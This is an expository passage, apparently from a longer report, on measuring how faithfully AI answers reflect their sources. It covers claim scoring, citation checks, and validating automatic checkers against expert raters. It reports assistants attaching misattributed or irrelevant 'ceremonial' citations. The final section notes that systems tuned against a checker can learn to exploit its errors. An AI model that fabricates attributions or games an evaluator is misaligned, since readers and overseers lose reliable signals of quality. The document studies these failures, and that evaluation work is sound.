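PerplexityAI, the only one of the three that searched the web, often copied material from its search results that had nothing to do with the person, so its published score partly measures relevance. The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but the columns would give a reader quite different impressions of how many of PerplexityAI's relevant facts had support.

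### The LiveRAG faithfulness score

The method can also distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. The LiveRAG Challenge, a 2025 competition, scored 25 teams this way. Each team had two hours to answer 500 questions from a shared collection of web pages. A language model extracted the claims from each answer and compared them with the passages the team had retrieved (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, in *SIGIR 2025*). A claim was scored against each passage as 1 if the passage implied it, 0 if the passage was neutral and −1 if the passage contradicted it. The highest of these values became the claim's score, and the answer's score was the average over its claims, so scores ran from −1 to 1.

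The drug answer would score (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5, or 0.6. A judge who considers claim 4 contradicted, because the trial did not test children, would give it 0.4.

Keeping the highest value means that a claim counts as supported if even one passage supports it, which makes sense when the evidence is scattered. But it also hides most contradictions, because a claim gets −1 only if every passage contradicts it. If one passage contradicts a claim and nine others don't mention it, the highest value is 0, the same as if no passage had contradicted it.

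That makes some published results hard to explain. One team scored −0.988 and another −0.911. Carmel and colleagues attribute one of these scores to the team having aggressively shortened its passages. Shortening passages should leave claims unsupported, which the formula scores as 0. Perhaps the model gave −1 to claims that merely lacked support, in which case the score didn't separate the two kinds of failure.

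To save money, the organizers evaluated only the first 300 words of an answer and the first ten passages, although one team had used 50. A claim supported only by a later passage would therefore have looked unsupported. More than a dozen annotators later reviewed the 13 leading teams by hand, rating coverage, relatedness and quality. Their ratings agreed well with the automatic scores for correctness but do not show whether the faithfulness scores were right.

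The results show that a team can score high on faithfulness and low on correctness. In the second of the competition's two sessions, the team with the lowest correctness score had the second-highest faithfulness score, 0.656, almost the same as the winner's.

### What the fraction hides

Because every claim has the same weight, deleting either the dangerous claim about children or the harmless one about taking the drug by mouth raises the drug answer's score from 60% to 75%. Krishna and colleagues considered weighting the units but decided against it because importance varies by field and by reader. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, also weights claims equally. A simple remedy is to report the number of potentially harmful unsupported claims alongside the score.

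The fraction also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer consisting only of "The trial enrolled 120 adults" scores 100%. Min and colleagues give a less obvious example, a short biography of Mary I of England in which nearly every fact is supported. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen. In a comparison scored by software, two families of small models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had about the same share of supported facts at the same size. But at 13 billion parameters, Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts and Vicuna's about 51. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with the number of facts per answer and the share of prompts declined.

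Padding, by contrast, raises the score. Suppose the drug answer also included five more supported claims: that 80 people took the drug, that 40 took placebo, that pain fell in 54 of the first group, that it fell in 14 of the second, and that the trial had a placebo group. Its score would rise from 60% to 80%, even though it would still contain the claim about children. Comparing systems on the number of unsupported claims per answer avoids this problem, because adding true claims doesn't change that number.

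### Whether people agree more on claims

The best direct comparison comes from Krishna and colleagues, who obtained both kinds of judgment for the same 120 summaries, with three annotators for each kind. Some of the summaries were of science fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. The table gives the standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale:

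| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

This is partly because each claim counts for only a small share of the score. If two raters disagree about 2 of 20 claims, their scores differ by at most 10 points, and not at all if the disagreements go in opposite directions. Raters who give the whole summary a single score could disagree about the same two claims and differ by more than 10 points.

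A smaller spread between raters doesn't prove higher reliability, though, because reliability also depends on how much the summaries differ. If clause-by-clause scores all fell in a narrow range, the raters would be closer together but no better at telling good summaries from bad. Krishna and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They correlated each set of human scores with several automatic measures, and compressing the scores into a narrower range doesn't change a correlation. For the biomedical papers, the 95% confidence intervals for these correlations averaged 0.15 wide with clause-by-clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores.

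For the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study and the clause judgments from newly hired freelancers, so some of that large gap may be due to the difference in raters. The advantage of judging clause by clause should shrink for short answers, because a one-sentence summary contains only two or three clauses, and judging it in parts is hardly different from judging it whole.

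Two other studies found high agreement on individual claims, but neither has faithfulness ratings of whole answers for comparison. In the biography study, two freelancers both labeled the facts in a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of them for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If they used the three labels in about the same proportions as in the full data, the kappas would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. The two annotators in *ragR* disagreed on only 17 of 383 statements, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.75 for the three source documents. Kappa is lower there because nearly all the statements were supported.

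In both cases the raters received a finished list of claims. They would have had more to disagree about if each had first split the answer into claims. A single disagreement can also change a short answer's score a lot. The *ragR* answers about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* contained 2.6 statements on average, so changing one label typically moves an answer's score by more than a third of the scale.

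Claim-by-claim checking is expensive. Each biography had 26 to 41 facts and cost about $4 to check. Krishna and colleagues found that annotators who judged a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as when every clause was judged (a Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. Sampling is riskier when errors are rare. If one of an answer's 20 claims is dangerous, a rater who checks a random half will miss it half the time.

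### Citation recall and precision

Many systems attach citations to their statements, which saves the rater from searching for the passage but means the rater must also check the citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose the drug answer draws on two sources, the trial report and a leaflet that reads "Take one tablet by mouth with water."

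| Statement | Citations | Supported by its citations? | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial enrolled 120 adults | Report | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. About two-thirds on the drug had less pain | Report, leaflet | yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3. That is nearly twice the placebo rate | none | no | – |
| 4. The drug is safe for children | Report, leaflet | no | 0 of 2 |
| 5. It is taken by mouth | Leaflet | yes | 1 of 1 |

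Recall is 3 of 5, or 60%, and precision is 3 of 6, or 50%. Faithfulness to the two sources together is 80%, because the report supports statement 3 even though the answer doesn't cite it there.

A system could raise its recall by citing every source after every sentence, but this would greatly reduce its precision. It could get perfect precision by citing a source for only the easiest statement, so a study needs to report both measures. Some citations support a claim only in combination. If one paper gives the improvement rate on the drug and another gives the rate on placebo, neither alone supports the claim that the drug's rate is "nearly twice" the placebo's, but a fair rule credits both citations.

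A citation can still be poor even if the source exists and supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also asks whether the source is adequate for the user's purpose. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted citations by whether the source was real and whether it contained the information. One category was for links that led to the right information but in a different source from the one named. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) checks each claim against the cited evidence and also records whether the supporting source is credible.

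### Doctors checking medical citations

SourceCheckup is a program that checks medical answers claim by claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, used it to test five models on 1,200 questions, which GPT-4 wrote from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 also split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source the answer listed. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it.

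This is a lenient version of citation recall, because the supporting source could be attached to a different sentence. Wu and colleagues chose it because the models cited sources so differently that the researchers couldn't tell which source belonged to which statement. The measure doesn't penalize irrelevant sources, so they reported the share of unused links separately.

One doctor compared 330 statements the program had extracted with the 72 answers they came from. All 330 were in the answers, but the program had missed 6 others. Experts rarely check this splitting step. Three doctors then judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. But the doctors were asked to score whether GPT-4's verdict was correct, so if they saw the verdict before making up their minds, it may have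 swayed them toward it.

For the four models without web access, only 40% to 70% of links led to a valid page. GPT-4 with web search gave real links, but about 30% of its statements lacked support from its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

Those last two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. The answers in the doctors' sample averaged 4.6 statements. If GPT-4's answers with web search were about as long and each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 20% of the answers would have been fully supported, but just over half were. A user of that system would have found many answers with every statement supported and others with several unsupported statements, which the 70% average doesn't show.

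Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions in the journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, and about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were again unsupported. All of these models are now well out of date. The range also reflects a strict standard, since one unsupported statement fails an answer and a long answer has more chances to contain one.

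### Journalists checking news assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study in which people did all the rating. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and the organizers removed the assistants' names.

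For sourcing, the journalists answered one question about each whole answer: "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?" They could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. They found significant sourcing issues in 31% of the answers:

| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing issues |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
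| Perplexity | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be 18%. These percentages are not the reverse of citation recall, because the 31% covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, according to the EBU's press release (EBU, 2025). Forty-two percent of Gemini's answers had no direct link to any source, so a journalist could not check the support for those answers, whether or not their claims were true.

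Gemini often used phrases like "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or to nothing. The EBU and BBC suggest that the prompts may have contributed to this, because each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Users who ask a question without that request might see fewer false attributions.

The journalists' comments describe failures of both recall and precision. ChatGPT listed figures for China's exports that neither of its two sources seemed to contain. In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links but used only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Perplexity also based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning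 that it was satire. Such a source may well support the claim and still be the wrong one to use.

A whole-answer rating reflects severity, which the fraction of supported claims does not measure. The instructions defined an issue as significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. But the rating can't show how much of an answer failed, so an answer with one seriously misattributed claim out of ten gets the same mark as one with no supported claims.

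Each journalist rated about ten of these answers, all from their own broadcaster's set. A difference between two countries could therefore come from the answers or from stricter journalists. Comparisons between assistants are more reliable because every broadcaster rated all four assistants.

Project teams then checked whether the evidence for every significant issue was clear and the classification correct. This would have removed many false alarms. The teams had less chance to catch serious errors in answers that a journalist had passed, so the published percentages may be too low.

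## Automatic checkers and how they are tested against experts

An automatic checker is a program that assesses whether a source supports a claim or an answer. It can check thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. Researchers usually decide how far to trust a checker by comparing its results with people's judgments, so the quality of the human labels limits what they can learn from the comparison.

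### Entailment classifiers and model judges

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model trained for one task. It receives a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. Developers train the classifier on a large set of passage–claim pairs labeled by people, adjusting it until it gives the right label a high probability. A researcher then counts a claim as supported if its probability of entailment is above a chosen cut-off, such as 0.5. Raising the cut-off catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones.

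A classifier learns whatever standard of support its labelers applied. Many training sets pair single sentences, so classifiers trained on them have trouble with long sources. A common workaround is to split the source into chunks, score the claim against each one and keep the highest score, as the LiveRAG competition did with passages. A claim that rests on two distant passages may then score low against both. A small classifier can also fail on claims that require arithmetic. To accept "About two-thirds of those on the drug had less pain", it has to divide 54 by 80.

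A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print the instructions they gave GPT-4o. These include a version of the "according to" test and a warning that fluent text can contain slight inaccuracies. The judge answers "full support", "partial support" or "no support", with no explanation.

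A researcher can change a model judge's standard by rewriting its instructions, without retraining it. But the judge may count a true claim as supported because of what it learned in training, even when the source text doesn't support it. A pain specialist might make the same mistake with "taken by mouth". Thakur and colleagues also had the impression that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time than with several, but showing passages one at a time makes it harder to credit a claim that needs two of them together.

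### What wrong labels do to a validation

Suppose an expert labels 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported and gets 100 of them wrong. A perfect checker will agree with the expert on 900 claims and disagree on the 100 errors. A study that treats the expert's labels as the truth will report that the checker is 90% accurate.

Less accurate checkers can do worse or better than this:

| Checker | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
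|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of claims, independently of the expert | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong on exactly the claims the expert got wrong | 90% | 100% |

The checker that shares the expert's mistakes comes first, ahead of the perfect one. If the errors are independent and the expert's error rate e is known, we can recover the true figure:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

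For the checker in the middle row, this gives (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 90%. However, the expert's and the checker's errors are probably not independent, because both may be wrong about the same misleading claim.

The distortion is much larger when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 claims are supported and 50 are not, and that the expert mislabels 10% of each kind. The expert then marks 140 claims unsupported, but only 45 of them are. A perfect checker flags all 50 unsupported claims, including those 45. Because 45 is 32% of 140, the checker appears to catch only 32% of unsupported claims when it is scored against the expert's labels.

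In the datasets where Seo and colleagues found 6.7% of the statements mislabeled, a perfect checker would score at most about 93% accuracy, so a gap of two or three points between good checkers may come from labeling errors.

An expert's reliability also limits how closely a checker's numerical scores can correlate with the expert's. Even if the checker's scores matched the true quality of the answers exactly, the correlation would be only the square root of the expert's reliability, or 0.77 for a reliability of 0.60.

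*Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance* (Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot for compliance questions at an accounting firm. GPT-4o's scores for 124 answers correlated at 0.70 with domain experts' scores, and the team concluded that the judge could replace the experts. A perfect judge would get that correlation if the experts' reliability were 0.49, but the study doesn't report their reliability, so we can't tell whether the judge or the experts limited the correlation. The team then used the judge to compare settings whose average scores were as close as 3.76 and 3.79 out of 5. A correlation of 0.70 on individual answers gives little assurance that experts would find the same difference.

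*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude as judge because it agreed best with human labels, at over 80%. The labels were "correct", "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the comparison tested how well Claude judges correctness, not whether it can tell if a source supports an answer. A judge chosen for the highest agreement is also likely to do slightly worse on new answers, because some of its lead was luck. Claude was also one of the systems being tested, and came first with 62% correct answers against 60% for DeepSeek R1. A small preference for its own style of answer could produce that lead.

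### Support judgments at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly series of evaluations called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, teams submitted answers that cited passages for each sentence. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of how well the cited passages supported the sentences with those of trained NIST judges, for 45 systems and 36 questions. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the judges looked only at the first to save money.

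For 22 of the questions, people judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch. For the other 14, they judged 4,165 pairs with GPT-4o's label in front of them. The labels were distributed as follows:

| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| People, shown GPT-4o's label | 44% | 26% | 31% |
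| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49% | 32% | 19% |

When people labeled the pairs from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of them. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each used each label, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, averaging 64% over these pairs compared with 53% for the people, if partial support counts as half.

The two still ranked the systems similarly. Kendall's tau was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. As with human raters, equal leniency toward every system does not change the ranking.

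*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes longer, multi-part questions and a support judge built on GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In a separate task, rating retrieved passages for relevance, a group of models ranked systems much as NIST's assessors did, but matched the assessors less closely on individual questions. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) covers another 2025 TREC track, on judging the trustworthiness of news. Its automatic judge checks whether a text covers the points in a rubric. The judge's ranking of systems had a tau of 0.872 with the human ranking for written reports, but only 0.678 for lists of questions a reader should ask.

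### Who was right when they disagreed

A low agreement figure doesn't show which side made the errors. To find out, Thakur and colleagues picked 537 disagreements at random and had another person judge them from scratch. On the questions that NIST's judges had also judged from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time, the NIST judge's 31%, and neither 18%.

The team concludes that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people. But the new judge rejected GPT-4o's label in almost half of the cases where GPT-4o and NIST disagreed. Even if the new judge had accepted every label on which the two agreed, that judge would have matched GPT-4o on only about 78% of all pairs and NIST on about 70%.

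The new judge also favored one rating, marking half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked about half as partially supported and NIST's judges marked 47% as unsupported. One more judge can't establish which of these standards is right. Ratings from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o's much more than with NIST's, with a kappa of 0.60 against −0.20 on the disputed pairs from the same questions. This is weak confirmation of GPT-4o's ratings because two language models may make the same errors.

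GPT-4o and the NIST judges made different kinds of mistakes in the disputed cases. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", and overlooked details at the end of a sentence. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the claim. The NIST judges missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They occasionally rated a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't mention it, perhaps because they knew it was true.

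### Seeing the model's label first

Agreement was 72% when people could see GPT-4o's label and 56% when they could not, and kappa was about 0.57 compared with 0.33. Nobody judged the same pair under both conditions, so these results don't show that seeing the label changed people's minds. The 14 questions with visible labels may have been easier than the other 22.

The details suggest that seeing GPT-4o's label did influence people somewhat. GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in both sets, so the questions were probably not very different. Nearly all the added agreement came from a drop in milder disagreements. The share of pairs that GPT-4o rated as fully supported and a person rated as unsupported didn't fall. It was 6.3% when people could see GPT-4o's label and 5.9% when they couldn't. This is what we would expect if people accept a suggested label when they are unsure and overrule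 it when it looks plainly wrong.

A better test would show the model's label for a random half of the pairs under each question. Or people could record their own label, see the model's, and then decide whether to change theirs. Until someone has measured how seeing the model's label affects people's choices, a team shouldn't use labels made with its suggestions to validate that model. Those labels can still be useful as final labels, since a suggestion might help a reader find evidence they had missed.

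### A falling correlation in a medical study

Agreement with an expert can also appear to fall because the answers have improved. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, most of them about recovery from surgery: the unmodified model, one with further training on 450 sample answers, one with retrieval, and a hybrid with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one clinical expert each scored the faithfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. They compared the answers with a reference answer rather than the retrieved passages, so the scores are closer to a measure of correctness.

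The rank correlation between judge and expert fell from 0.901 for the unmodified model to 0.734 for the hybrid. Prabha and colleagues suggest that the adapted systems' answers were more complex and harder to judge automatically. But the scores also became much less spread out, which lowers a correlation even if judge and expert are as close as before. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, we can estimate how far apart the two were:

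variance of the difference = a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b

Here a and b are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and r is their correlation.

| Version | Correlation | Expert's SD | Judge's SD | Estimated SD of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.901 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| Further training | 0.882 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Retrieval | 0.821 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid | 0.734 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

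The judge's scores were closer in points to the expert's on the hybrid's answers than on the unmodified model's. If the difference had stayed at 0.75 points while the spread of scores narrowed, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.54, below the actual 0.734. The same calculation starting from the version with further training gives about 0.78 for the hybrid. The narrower spread can therefore explain most or all of the decline in correlation.

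The test questions help explain the spread. Thirty of the 150 had nothing to do with surgery, and the systems were supposed to decline them. The unmodified model, which had no instruction to decline, answered all 30, and the hybrid declined all 30. The judge and the expert could probably agree easily that those 30 answers were bad.

The two also scored how much unsupported content each answer contained. On this measure, the correlation was 0.813 for the hybrid and 0.725 for the version with further training. If complexity were the cause, the hybrid should have had the lowest correlation again.

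My estimate can't rule out that the judge got worse at telling good answers from slightly flawed ones. The median score was 5 for every version, and two raters who both give mostly 5s can't differ by much. A better test would plant errors in the hybrid's answers and compare how many the judge and the expert each found. Because only one expert scored faithfulness, we don't know whether a second expert would have done better than 0.734.

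### Interpretive answers

Checkers have particular trouble with claims about what a speaker means. Han and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge all 3,560 interpretations in their study of teacher interviews, including the 60 that people rated.

As we saw, the judge marked down an interpretation of astonishment that the raters considered excellent. It also overrated an interpretation in which a model inferred, from a short reply that included the words "for math teacher", that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, while the raters' average was 2.2. The judge's coherence scores were almost useless for telling interpretations apart, since 59 of the 60 got the maximum.

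The judge's overall ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.28). Han and colleagues recommend using such a judge only to eliminate weak models, because the judge and the human raters ranked the same two models lowest. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten. The researchers had also dropped two of the judge's five criteria from its overall score after finding that those two mostly correlated negatively with the human ratings, which made agreement with the human ranking more likely.

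Agreement also depends on the criterion and the scale. In *The Coverage Illusion*, the judge's correlation with the annotators was 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.78 for relevance. In both *RECITE* and the grading-scale experiment by Li and colleagues, models agreed with people more closely on some scales than on others.

### The alternative annotator test

A correlation or an accuracy figure doesn't tell a team whether a checker is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more practical question: does the model represent a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does? Their test has six steps:

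1. Have at least three people and the model score the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, measure how close the model comes to the remaining people, and how close the excluded person comes to them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the excluded person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. A tie counts for both.
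4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is based on the squared differences from the remaining people's scores.

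Suppose that three experts and a model score 100 answers. With one expert set aside, the model is closer to the other two on 25 answers, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 70% and the expert's is 75%. For experts, Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2, so the model's share has to be significantly above 55%, which is 20 points below the expert's. The p-value is about 0.02, and if the comparisons with the other two experts give the same numbers, the model passes against all three even after the correction for multiple comparisons. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.25 and the model would fail.

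The model in this example passes although it did slightly worse than the expert. This is deliberate, because the test is meant to determine whether the saving justifies a small loss of quality. The result therefore depends heavily on ε. In a comparison of four models, almost all passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. A team should choose ε before seeing the results and explain its choice.

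In their main experiments, Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed, with at least one version of the instructions, on nine of the datasets. On the dataset for judging emotional support for young people, all the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten qualities.

### When only one expert is available

The test also has a version for a single expert. The team recruits several non-experts to score the same items as the expert, then checks whether the model's scores are closer to the expert's than each non-expert's are. The team measures closeness on each item as the distance from the expert's score. The remaining steps are the same.

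Prabha's team could have used this version by having a few non-experts, such as medical students, score the same answers for faithfulness. If the model judge passed, that would justify using it instead of the students to extend the expert's work. It wouldn't show that the judge could replace the expert, or that the expert was right, because the test treats the expert's scores as the truth. If the expert is 10 points too strict, the test favors the model that best matches that strictness. The test is also easier to pass when the non-experts are weak, so a study should describe them.

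The original version similarly assumes that the group's view is a good stand-in for the truth. If all three experts miss the same kind of error, a model that finds it will look worse than one that doesn't.

Skewed scores, which are common for faithfulness, are a problem for either version. In one dataset of news summaries, 89% of the experts' scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. The small model Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and passed, while the stronger models, which gave a 5 only about 30% of the time, failed. Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge that always gave a 5 would pass too. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer scores, so that the few flawed summaries count as much in total as the many good ones.

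### Correcting many automatic scores with a few expert ones

A team can also use a biased checker without accepting its average at face value. In 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a small expert sample to correct a large set of automatic scores. For an average, the formula is

estimate = checker's average on the large set + average of (expert's score − checker's score) on the small set

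Suppose a checker scores 2,000 answers for faithfulness, and the average is 80%. An expert and the checker both score another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the checker's average is 81% and the expert's is 74%, so the correction is −7 points and the corrected estimate is 73%. This estimate is one point below the expert's average because the checker scored the 100 answers one point higher than the 2,000, which suggests that they were slightly better than usual.

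The standard error combines the uncertainty in the two parts. If the checker's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the differences have one of 9 points, it is

√(20² ÷ 2,000 + 9² ÷ 100) = 1.0 point

If the expert's scores also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 scores alone would have a standard error of 20 ÷ √100, or 2.0 points. The expert would have to score about 400 answers to reduce that error to 1.0 point without the checker.

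The gain depends on how closely the checker follows the expert from one answer to the next:

| Correlation between checker and expert | Standard error | Expert scores needed for the same precision without the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 95 |

With a correlation of 0.5, using the expert alone would work as well as adding the checker. A later version of the method gives a weak checker's scores less weight, so they do little harm.

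The 100 answers have to be a random sample. If the expert reviews only the answers that the checker flagged, the correction will be wrong for the rest. A new system also needs its own expert sample, because the checker may overrate one system and underrate another.

The method corrects the checker's scores to the expert's standard, including the expert's leniency. The standard error of 1.0 point is therefore too small, for the same reason that the standard error of any single expert's average is too small. Splitting the 100 answers among several experts helps here too.

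### Whether checkers can replace experts

The best argument for replacing experts with automatic checkers is that people are less reliable at this task than studies tend to assume. Even NIST's trained judges overlooked evidence that was on the page, and a checker doesn't get tired. GPT-4o's labels already ranked systems much as people's labels did, and today's models are far stronger than that 2024 model. Experts may also be more useful writing questions and rubrics than reading thousands of sentences.

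A checker applies one standard to everything it reads, so its mistakes don't cancel out as different people's can. Using several models helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. If developers use a checker to improve their system, the system can learn to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts. Its scores will then rise even if the answers get no better, and only someone who judges the answers without relying on the checker will notice.

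For now, it is sensible to use checkers to compare systems and flag suspicious claims, and to have experts rate a random sample to establish the overall score. I would be slower to rely on checkers for interpretive claims and for errors that could hurt someone, because a checker can do well on average and still handle either badly.

If checkers become better than the people who label the data, agreement with those people will stop being a useful test, because a better checker could score lower. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors. If they change a figure in the source, a claim based on the old figure is unsupported, whatever any rater thinks. A checker can also quote the passage behind each verdict so that readers can verify it.
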